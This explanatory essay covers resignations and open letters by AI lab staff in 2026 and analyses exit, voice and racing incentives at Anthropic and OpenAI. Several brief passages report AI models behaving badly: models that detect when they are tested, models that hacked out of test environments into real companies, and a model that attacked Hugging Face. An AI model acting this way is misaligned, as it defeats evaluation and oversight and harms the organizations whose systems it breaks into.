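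On February 9, Sharma announced that it was his last day at Anthropic, seven months before Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the same company. Sharma had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma's work included research on why chatbots flatter their users, defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He might well have known if Anthropic had been hiding a serious failure in any of these areas.

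He shared the letter with his colleagues and then posted it on X. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to, but feared for a world threatened by "interconnected crises" as well as by AI. He came closest to criticizing Anthropic when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026) and mentioned pressure to set aside what matters most. He did not mention any decision, test or broken promise. If he first raised a specific complaint with his managers, nobody has made it public.

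Many readers were impatient with this. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's four footnotes and closing poem. Victor Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics."

According to CNN, Anthropic replied that it was grateful for Sharma's research and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. This was a fair correction to headlines such as NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, since he had led one research team. Anthropic did not address the pressures he mentioned, but it's hard to see what it could have said about them, because he had not said what they were pressures to do.

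At least three explanations fit the letter. Sharma may have seen Anthropic break its own rules but felt unable to say so because of confidentiality or affection for his colleagues. He may have thought the company was doing about as well as anyone could in a bad situation. Or he may mainly have wanted a different life, since he planned to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech," as Elliott reported for the British radio station LBC. Outsiders tended to choose the explanation that matched their existing view of Anthropic. That same week, the company's safety report on its newest model found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse," according to Tech Brew. Sharma had worked on bioterrorism, but nothing in the letter as reported connects his departure to that finding.

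A vague warning is still weak evidence of a problem. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a serious hidden failing at a company at 20 percent, and a departing senior safety researcher has a 6 percent chance of writing such a letter if there is one and a 4 percent chance if there isn't. The letter should then raise their estimate to 27 percent. Now suppose he had written instead that Anthropic skipped a particular test before a particular launch. People rarely invent accusations that colleagues could refute within a day, so the chances might be 5 percent if there is a failing and 0.5 percent if there isn't, and the estimate should rise to 71 percent. It should fall again if Anthropic then produced the test results, but no document could similarly rebut a statement that the world is in peril.

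The letter probably did Sharma less harm than a specific accusation would have. He gave up his salary and any unvested equity in a company that LBC valued at $350 billion, but he would have lost those by resigning quietly too. He criticized nobody by name and revealed no secrets, so he gave Anthropic little reason to act against him. He also identified no policy that Anthropic could change in response.

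Vagueness can also be honest, because someone may sense that a company's priorities are drifting without being able to point to one bad decision. Several small compromises may worry her more together than any of them would alone. Still, she would help outsiders more by describing two or three of those compromises, or by saying that she knows of no rule the company has broken, than by expressing general alarm.

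### Zoë Hitzig's essay on advertising

Hitzig also left on February 9, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the same day. Two days later The New York Times published her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. She had spent two years at the company helping to decide how to build and price its models, and had worked on its early safety policies.

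Hitzig conceded that ads are not wrong in themselves and that they can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. She objected to building them on what she called an "archive of human candor." For years people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. A company that sells advertising on top of such conversations, she argued, could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Loss of control over AI played no part in her argument.

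OpenAI had promised to label ads clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to follow these rules but doubted that later versions would, because advertising revenue gave the company "strong incentives to override its own rules." She cited Facebook, which had promised users control of their data and votes on policy changes, then gradually abandoned both promises.

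Her evidence that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding was weaker than the rest. She cited press reports that the company was trying to increase its number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering, and did not claim to have seen this herself. The analogy with Facebook shows that such erosion can happen, but OpenAI can also rely on subscriptions and business customers.

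She then offered three alternatives to choosing between ads and a product only for the rich:

- Businesses that use AI to do work people once did could pay a surcharge that subsidizes free access, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- OpenAI could keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversational data it may use for them.
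- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records.

Hitzig does not say in the essay whether she had opposed the ads inside OpenAI. She describes slowly realizing that the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. In Hirschman's terms, she had come to think *p* was close to zero.

Her terms are not public, but if she had the typical package described earlier, leaving after two years would have cost her about $1 million in unvested equity. She had an academic position as a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows. OpenAI had also promised in 2024 not to cancel critics' vested units, which made her essay much less risky than it would have been two years earlier.

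### Checking her objection against later events

OpenAI did not answer when Scripps News asked about the essay, and it does not seem to have replied to Hitzig directly, but its executives have addressed the concerns she raised. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, who runs the company's efforts to earn money from its products, says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that OpenAI has refused some of its advertising partners' requests. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that his colleague Samantha Jacobson promised to protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue, and notes that Facebook and Google had made similar promises.

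Hitzig's claims were precise enough for outsiders to test. The most useful evidence comes from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, which explains how OpenAI's software chooses ads, and from The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, a Russian-language summary of tests by the news site 404 Media.

| Point in Hitzig's essay | Situation in autumn 2026 | Source |
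|---|---|---|
| Ads would appear at the bottom of answers | Most do, but since October some appear beside generated images | The Insider |
| Ads would not influence answers | OpenAI says they do not | AdExchanger |
| Ads could draw on the archive of private conversations | With personalization on, the software can use "nonsensitive information" from past conversations | Search Engine Journal |
| Companies have incentives to profile users | Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, and can aim ads at the people on a list if more than 25,000 match | The Insider |

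She was partly right. Ads now appear outside their original position, although none of the five principles Shomair cites covers placement. OpenAI also uses past conversations to choose ads, which is close to what she feared. In Search Engine Journal's example, a user who plans a hiking trip and later asks about a shoe brand might see an ad for hiking shoes. That example is fairly harmless, but the safeguard depends on how OpenAI defines "nonsensitive." Nobody has shown that ads change ChatGPT's answers or manipulate its users. Advertisers receive only aggregate results, and the minimum of 25,000 matches makes it harder to single out a small group.

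None of this persuaded OpenAI to change course. The pilot had required advertisers to spend at least $200,000, but by May any American business could buy ads through a self-service system, according to PPC Land (2026). At the end of August, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted any of Hitzig's three alternatives, though its business customers may already help pay for free users without a formal surcharge.

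Hitzig made the clearest case of the three but saw the least change. Adult mode is still on hold, though its best-known critic never spoke publicly. The difference probably has more to do with the revenue at stake and the number of people objecting than with the quality of the arguments. Staff, advisers and investors all resisted adult mode, and OpenAI could shelve it before it had earned anything. Hitzig left alone, over a business that soon brought in $1 billion a year. In the model used earlier for the threatened walkout, *S* (the value to the company of keeping her) was far below 1.

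Other people can still use her essay. A journalist can repeat 404 Media's tests next year and compare the results with the promises she listed, and a legislator who likes the idea of an independent board can propose one without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI could also answer much of her objection by letting outside researchers test whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers.

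## The staff letter of July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Sharma and Hitzig each resigned alone in February 2026. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of competing AI developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

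### What the staff asked for

The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Researchers call this kind of automation recursive self-improvement, because AI systems would design and train their own successors. The signatories added that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

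The letter's signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 on August 2. A copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 also signed as employees of its competitors, so they still had a voice in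 the industry, though no longer inside OpenAI. Leike, Markov and Saunders were at Anthropic, and Schulman was at a newer developer, Thinking Machines.

The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the AI blogger thezvi relays an estimate from the first evening that 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. The estimate is rough because it takes employee numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, and many of those who didn't sign may not have seen the statement in time.

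Some critics thought the signatories had watered down their message. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it was "softpedaling." His main example was the phrase "address emerging risks," which a reader might take to mean fixing today's security failures, while a signatory might mean preventing machines from replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it, because a blunter statement would have lost many signatures.

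The signatories' comments show the range of views the wording had to cover. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do." Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a careful plan to an improvised one.

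### Voice that the employer endorses

Signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed is one of the least risky ways for an employee to dissent. The chance of retaliation (*r* in the formula) is close to zero, so the cost of speaking up (*c*) is too. Of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, four did so anonymously. Only 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of the July 2026 letter, or 24 percent, withheld their names. That some still did suggests that they feared colleagues or future employers, or just disliked publicity.

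The letter was addressed to the government, which made signing it even less risky. Demanding that Anthropic or OpenAI delay its next model would have set the signatories against their managers, and some would have lost a bonus or a promotion. The request for international tools required no immediate action from either company. Some people still used the occasion to criticize their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, under his own name, that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

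Signing demanded little of employees, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly someone feels, and an ambitious employee could even have signed to please her managers. But the number of signatures could still be useful. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. For example, three developers might each be willing to accept a slowdown if both of the others did. If each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that any one rival would agree, it puts the chance that both would agree at 25 percent and may not propose a slowdown. If the letter raises the estimate for each rival to 80 percent, the estimate for both rises to 64 percent.

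This works only if each company would prefer a joint slowdown to racing ahead while its rivals wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Good intentions are not enough in that case, and somebody has to check for cheating and punish it. American competition law may also restrict agreements between rivals to develop products more slowly, a difficulty that several signatories mentioned. The signatories therefore had good reasons to write to the government, which was also safer than confronting a manager.

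Two readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether this would work. One pointed out that the OpenAI staff letter of 2023 succeeded because it put pressure on management, and doubted that Washington would hand decisions about a military technology to an international body. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to officials who know they don't understand the subject, because a credible public warning helps them justify acting. The letter may also help staff later, since employees can cite their company's endorsement if it lobbies against tools for pacing AI.

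### Coxon's charges

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had worked for three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, shortly after The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Gizmodo. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of rushing to build a self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

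Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to behave worse. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

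Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now detect when people are testing them, which makes the test results harder to trust.

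This admission weakens his case against Anthropic but makes him more believable, since someone trying to damage the company would be unlikely to volunteer it. But he had been there for only four months, so he had seen little of how Anthropic behaves when a safety test threatens a launch. His charge of irresponsibility is about what the company is trying to build and how fast. It would hold even if Anthropic kept every promise in its safety policy, but not if the danger were much smaller than he believes.

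SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's post on X. Like the imaginary pretraining engineer, he was objecting to conduct that he did not claim was illegal, and he did so in public.

### The equity he gave up and the equity he kept

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested. He left two months too early to receive any. If his package was like the typical OpenAI one described earlier, worth $2 million over four years, staying those two months would have earned him $250,000. His package may well have been worth more. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

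He was answering a common suspicion that warnings of doom are meant to advertise how powerful a company's products are. Leaving before vesting is good evidence that this wasn't his motive. It doesn't show that he was right about the risk, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until May 2024, calling its conduct irresponsible could have cost him that equity, so he benefited from the promise that Kokotajlo and others had helped extract from the company. On November 9, at Stanford University, he called the stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it because "I like money, bro." According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), people ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he pledged the full value of his shares to AI safety organizations.

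The remark was embarrassing, but his stake in OpenAI had made his warning slightly more credible than if he had sold all his shares first. The kind of slowdown he wanted would probably reduce their value, so he had been arguing against his own financial interest.

### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. According to The Next Web, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

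Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, also posted a thread in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Nolan reports that Marks also pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

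Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and many serious researchers would put it far lower, but it is not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

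Many people found the replies more alarming than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that former employees had made such claims before and that the real shock was the responses from people still at the company. His title treats an admission of danger as a threat. That is unfair to Hubinger, who works on reducing the danger, but it is understandable when a company's own safety researchers talk this way while it prepares its next model.

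### Whether his exit produced their voice

Both men were answering Coxon, so his resignation clearly prompted those posts on those days. Hirschman saw the same effect in East Germany, where departures led people who stayed to speak up. Coxon's departure also gave the two men an unusually large audience. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

It is less clear that Coxon changed what anyone was willing to say. He, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July letter, and Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, ran teams devoted to the risks he described. In the earlier numerical example, exits restore dissent by making hesitant employees more likely to object, and neither man seems to have been hesitant. Better evidence would be a junior engineer on a product team who had never mentioned these risks but began to raise them in meetings after September 8,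 though outsiders would rarely hear about such a case.

Hubinger and Marks also agreed with only part of what Coxon said. They confirmed that people at Anthropic fear a catastrophe and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent it. Hubinger did not accept that the company was behaving irresponsibly, because he thought it was trying its best. His complaint was mostly about the state of the science, whereas the Leipzig demonstrators who shouted that they were staying wanted the government to change.

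### Staying because the rivals would be worse

Hirschman's loyal member stays because she is attached to an organization and expects someone to fix it. The loyalty Coxon described at Anthropic requires neither the attachment nor the expectation. An employee can dislike the company's direction, doubt she can change it, and still stay because she thinks a less careful company would otherwise build the most powerful systems first. The same reasoning applies to what Hirschman called public evils, which people can't escape by leaving an organization, since the employee would have to live with whatever the rival built.

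The strongest form of the argument compares probabilities. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if Anthropic gets there first and 20 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic did not compete, a rival would certainly be first. If it competes, it has an even chance of being first, but competing may also make everyone hurry, which adds to the risk whoever wins. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

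| Invented case | Risk if Anthropic is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does not compete | | 20% | 20% |
| Anthropic competes and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Anthropic competes, and hurrying adds 3 points | 13% | 23% | 18% |
| Anthropic competes, and hurrying adds 7 points | 17% | 27% | 22% |

In this example, competing is safer than staying out as long as hurrying adds less than 5 points to the overall risk. The advantage shrinks if racing also makes Anthropic careless, as Coxon feared. If Anthropic's own risk rose from 10 percent to 18 percent, the overall risk would be 19 percent before counting any general hurry. Competing would then be worse than staying out if hurrying added just over 1 point.

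Critics sometimes underrate this argument. A safety researcher who resigns does not stop the next training run, and the run may have worse safeguards without her. Amodei can also point to sacrifices the company has made. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, he listed its backing for SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological information, a delay to its Mythos model, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi, who relayed the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these were significant sacrifices, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. A company that had dropped out of the AI race could not have done most of these things.

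Calvin's own list supports the opposite view. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, abandoned commitments to slow down or stop alone, and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Calvin also quotes Anthropic's comment, after several companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place." If that is true, nearly anything that keeps the company in first place can count as safety work, including decisions that staff would have objected to elsewhere. Amodei disputed parts of the list.

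Employees can use the same reasoning at any company with a rival that looks worse. A researcher at OpenAI can fear Meta, one at Meta can fear a Chinese developer, and one in China can fear the Americans. Several of them could be correct, because every company except the least careful has a less careful rival. But when they all act on the belief, all the companies move faster. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. The belief also deserves extra suspicion because it makes it virtuous for employees to stay in very well-paid jobs.

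Fear of rivals also weakens employees' voice, which supporters of the argument tend to overlook. In Clark and colleagues' model, voice succeeds only when the threat to leave is credible. Managers know that an employee who thinks her departure would help a worse company is unlikely to go, so they can ignore her as long as they remain slightly more careful than the competition. Hirschman would have expected her to fight harder inside the company, as Goldwater's supporters did in their party, because she has nowhere better to go. She may well do so, but without a credible threat to leave she has to rely on persuasion.

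Coxon avoided this problem by leaving the industry, so no competitor gained his skills. His job made the choice easier. A pretraining researcher speeds up the race by making models more capable, whereas Hubinger and Marks work on lowering the risk if Anthropic wins it. All three could agree on the numbers in the table and still be right to make different choices.

### Influence or official dissent

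Hirschman's official dissenter, such as George Ball in the Johnson administration, is a predictable critic whose colleagues listen politely and carry on as before. Hubinger might appear to fit this description, because he says that his company has no plan for the most important problem in its field but continues to work there. He didn't say what would make him leave, so managers had no threat of resignation to consider.

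But Ball disagreed with the president, whereas Hubinger agrees with Anthropic's leaders about the size of the danger. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, pessimism is close to the official view there. An employee would be dissenting if she said that Anthropic should cancel a training run because AI might kill everyone, but not if she said only that AI might kill everyone. Neither man said that Anthropic should cancel a run.

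The test suggested earlier for safety teams was whether their objections had ever delayed anything, and by that test Amodei's example of Mythos counts in the pessimists' favor. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026, but by then their models had broken into other organizations' systems, which would have worried even executives who had never thought about extinction. Other decisions count the other way. In February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and it carried on automating its research. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28.

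Open pessimism differs from official dissent mainly in being public. Ball's objections stayed inside the government while the war escalated, so Johnson's critics could not use them. A senator can quote Hubinger at a hearing, and an investor or a job applicant can ask Anthropic why it is still building something its own staff say they can't control. So far the pessimists appear to have influenced public opinion more than their employers' plans.

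### What followed, and what Coxon caused

On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to bringing in the evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment. Coxon's resignation may have affected the essay's timing and tone, but there is no good evidence that it produced the idea. Amodei had signed a statement with almost the same title in July, and Altman had said before Coxon left, in a podcast interview quoted by Axios, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

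Much of the political response also began before Coxon quit. Senator Bernie Sanders reacted to Coxon's posts, but he and Representative Greg Casar had announced their planned bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development the week before the resignation, Common Dreams reported. Grassley tried and failed to pass his whistleblower bill later in September, but the bill was more than a year old. On October 5 the New York City Council heard testimony about AI risks from current and recently departed employees of AI developers, according to the Texas television station KSAT (2026). Coxon's fame probably made such hearings easier to arrange, though the summer's hacking incidents would have been reason enough to hold one.

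Fortune (2026) doubted that Coxon's argument explained the response to it, because more senior people had given essentially the same warning at least four times since 2023. The magazine credited the reach of his posts and the political climate instead. That seems right. In February, many readers had mocked the letter Sharma wrote on leaving the same company. By September, an AI model had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand insiders had signed the July letter, and a public backlash against AI was growing before the midterm elections. Coxon also wrote more plainly than Sharma, and within a day colleagues had confirmed what he said.

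Another Fortune article criticized him for leaving the public frightened and unsure what to do next. This was only partly fair because, according to CTech, he had suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. By November he was making a more definite request, that Anthropic refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, which he said the company planned to start as early as 2027. He had not explained who would enforce a ban in China or how an inspector would detect a secret training run. The signatories of the July letter had asked the government to help answer those questions.

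On November 13 Coxon gave a further reason for resigning, calling a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors "a major factor" in his decision (Infobae, *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar*, 2026). The chart shows improvements in pretraining efficiency. Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, explained there that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Multipliers compound, so two such improvements would cut the requirement to a sixteenth. Coxon thought the curve showed progress accelerating, and that the discovery of further improvements was about to be automated.

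Outsiders could not check much of this. The chart Anthropic showed investors has no numbers on its vertical axis, and a footnote describes the positions of the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the footnote left the chart without content, while Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, called it standard legal language. The line runs to October 2026, a month after Coxon left, so he had presumably seen an earlier version or the figures behind it. He said he wished he could discuss the absolute numbers but would keep his confidentiality agreement.

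According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Coxon had also called on other staff to rethink their work. It is hard to tell whether any of them left because of him. Counting every departure as his influence could mislead, since Thariq, who left in October, had defended the chart, and nothing reported connects his reasons with Coxon's. Anthropic's staff also had a strong financial reason to wait before leaving. The company sold shares to the public on November 18 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most of Coxon's former colleagues had become multimillionaires by the next day, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

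Coxon spent that day outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco with protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he told AFP. Companies usually stop staff from selling shares for some months after a listing, so many employees who share his worries may still have a financial reason to stay. Once they can sell, they can afford to leave, and it will be easier to see how many had stayed because they feared the company's rivals.

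## Staying and openly refusing the work

Around the time Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a writer on the forum where Habryka had raised the company's severance terms argued that concerned staff should stay rather than resign. In the writer's view, they should openly refuse any work they think harmful and let the company dismiss them if it wants to. The engineer who thought a legal training run reckless would tell her manager she won't work on it but would continue her other duties. Someone who thinks all of her company's work is harmful could refuse all work until the company changes course, for example by stopping its training runs.

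Hirschman would have counted an employee's open refusal to do a disputed task as voice, but the refusal also deprives the company of her labor on that task, as exit would.

### Why a dismissal might cost the company more

When a researcher resigns, executives can simply thank her. If they dismiss her for refusing to make AI systems more powerful, they have to defend their own decision, and the writer expected this to make bigger headlines. They could also lose their staff's trust. AI developers attract talented people partly by presenting their leaders as thoughtful and sincere, and dismissing a respected colleague without trying to negotiate would undermine that image. The writer therefore thought managers would talk to her first and might change something as a result.

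Her colleagues would see all of this firsthand, so a refusal may encourage hesitant employees to object. Unlike a resignation, it does not first remove an outspoken employee from the company.

The writer also argued that the company would be slower to replace her with someone who minds less. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an older appeal to AI staff, had made a similar point against quitting. He thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone, but he expected any replacement to be almost as capable as the person who left and far less concerned about the danger.

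The effect of one person's refusal depends on how many others can do the task. If 40 engineers share the work on a training run and one refuses, the other 39 can cover for her by each doing 2.6 percent more. If only five people know how to do the work, the remaining four would each have to do 25 percent more, and the run might be late.

Finally, the writer thought that outsiders would trust a refusal more than a resignation because the person refusing gives up more. Few companies want to hire, and few investors want to fund, someone who might stop working on principle. But a person who refuses keeps her salary until the company acts, and her equity keeps vesting, at about $42,000 a month on the typical OpenAI package described earlier. It is easier to admire Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth, than someone who draws a very large salary for doing less work.

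### What the company can do instead

Habryka replied that the company probably wouldn't fire her. It has plenty of money, so it could give her a post without influence and wait for a mistake that would make firing her look reasonable. An employee who resigns can choose the day and arrange press coverage for it, as Coxon apparently did, while one who waits to be fired leaves the timing to her employer.

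| Company's response | Who does the disputed work | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its plan | Nobody, or somebody under safer conditions | Whatever the company announces |
| Gives her other work, or a post without influence | Her colleagues | Almost nothing |
| Dismisses her at once for refusing | Her colleagues or a replacement | The dismissal, and perhaps the reason |
| Dismisses her months later for something else | Her colleagues or a replacement | The dismissal, with two conflicting explanations |

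Firing an employee who openly refuses the work would bring bad headlines only if the company did it immediately, which a sensible company would avoid. If it waits, outsiders could be as unsure about why she was fired as they are in Beiermeister's case. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect her refusal.

Several critics thought refusal was too hard to verify. Anyone can confirm that an employee has left a company, but if she says she is staying and doing only harmless work, arguing with her colleagues and giving away her salary, outsiders have to take most of it on trust, and she may be deceiving herself. "Harmful work" is also vague. A company asks its safety staff to do safety work, so a safety researcher who stops because she dislikes the company's general direction can look like someone who isn't doing her job. A refusal is clearer when the employee names one task and her reason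 for declining it.

Critics also worried that years inside a company distort a person's judgement. An employee has friends there, gets used to the money, and hears every day from colleagues who mostly think the company is doing well. She may still believe she is influencing them after mostly adopting their views. People who discussed this problem suggested that staff live well below their salaries, keep friends outside the company, and write down in advance what would make them leave. These precautions seem sensible, though someone whose judgement has already shifted can reinterpret her list. Leaving doesn't guarantee sound judgement either, because people who move into circles that admire resignations face a different kind of social pressure.

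One researcher reported trying something close to the proposal. They joined OpenAI determined not to work on anything harmful, which included making its models more capable, and kept to this from the first day. They warned that their experience was unusual because OpenAI's culture was different then, their first manager was very relaxed, and they already had a reputation in machine learning.

The report shows that a developer may tolerate a refusal from someone it badly wants to employ. It doesn't test the prediction about dismissal, because there was no confrontation and OpenAI could give the work to others. A refusal agreed from the beginning is also easier for a manager to accept than an engineer withdrawing from a project two weeks before it starts.

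### Breaking and binding

One skeptic asked for cases from other harmful industries, such as tobacco, in which some employees refused work and others resigned in public protest, but admitted that such cases might be hard to find. Political research offers a more systematic comparison. Just Security, an American law and policy site, points out that governments rely on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to administer policies and businesses to provide money. Scholars of protest call these groups pillars of support and study what happens when people inside them stop cooperating.

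In a 2025 guide for campaigners, Adam Fefer distinguished between breaking with an institution and binding within it. Breaking means leaving publicly. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) describes the Republican politician Chris Madel, who ended his campaign for governor and said he could not be a member of a party that sought retribution against his state's citizens. Binding means trying to change the institution from inside by quiet persuasion, refusing directives, or keeping a job that would otherwise go to someone more obedient.

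Fefer also sorts what people do into speaking, acting (such as organizing colleagues or suing) and standing in the way. In these terms, a loud resignation combines breaking with speaking, and the refusal proposal combines binding with standing in the way. Fefer's scheme separates an employee who complains and then does the work from one who complains and doesn't do it, while Hirschman's puts both in the same category.

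*Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025) offers some evidence on whether quiet outreach or pressure works better. Pinckney and Trilling took a random sample of periods in which elected governments were weakening democratic institutions, and recorded what resistance campaigns and people in four kinds of pillar did. According to figures from a 2024 version of the study, when campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, it moved towards defending democracy about 39 percent of the time. When they relied mainly on pressure, it did so less often than when there was no campaign.

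The researchers also found that once people inside the pillars had turned against the government, noncooperation, such as refusing orders, succeeded 67 percent of the time and verbal protest 33 percent. Yet verbal or physical protest made up 57 percent of the 293 tactics in the data.

These are correlations, and people may refuse orders mainly when the government already looks weak. Suppose every tactic succeeds 80 percent of the time against a weak government and 20 percent against a strong one. If 78 percent of the noncooperation but only 22 percent of the verbal protest took place under weak governments, noncooperation would succeed 67 percent of the time and protest 33 percent, even though both tactics were equally effective. The real gap may have a better explanation, but the percentages alone can't rule this one out.

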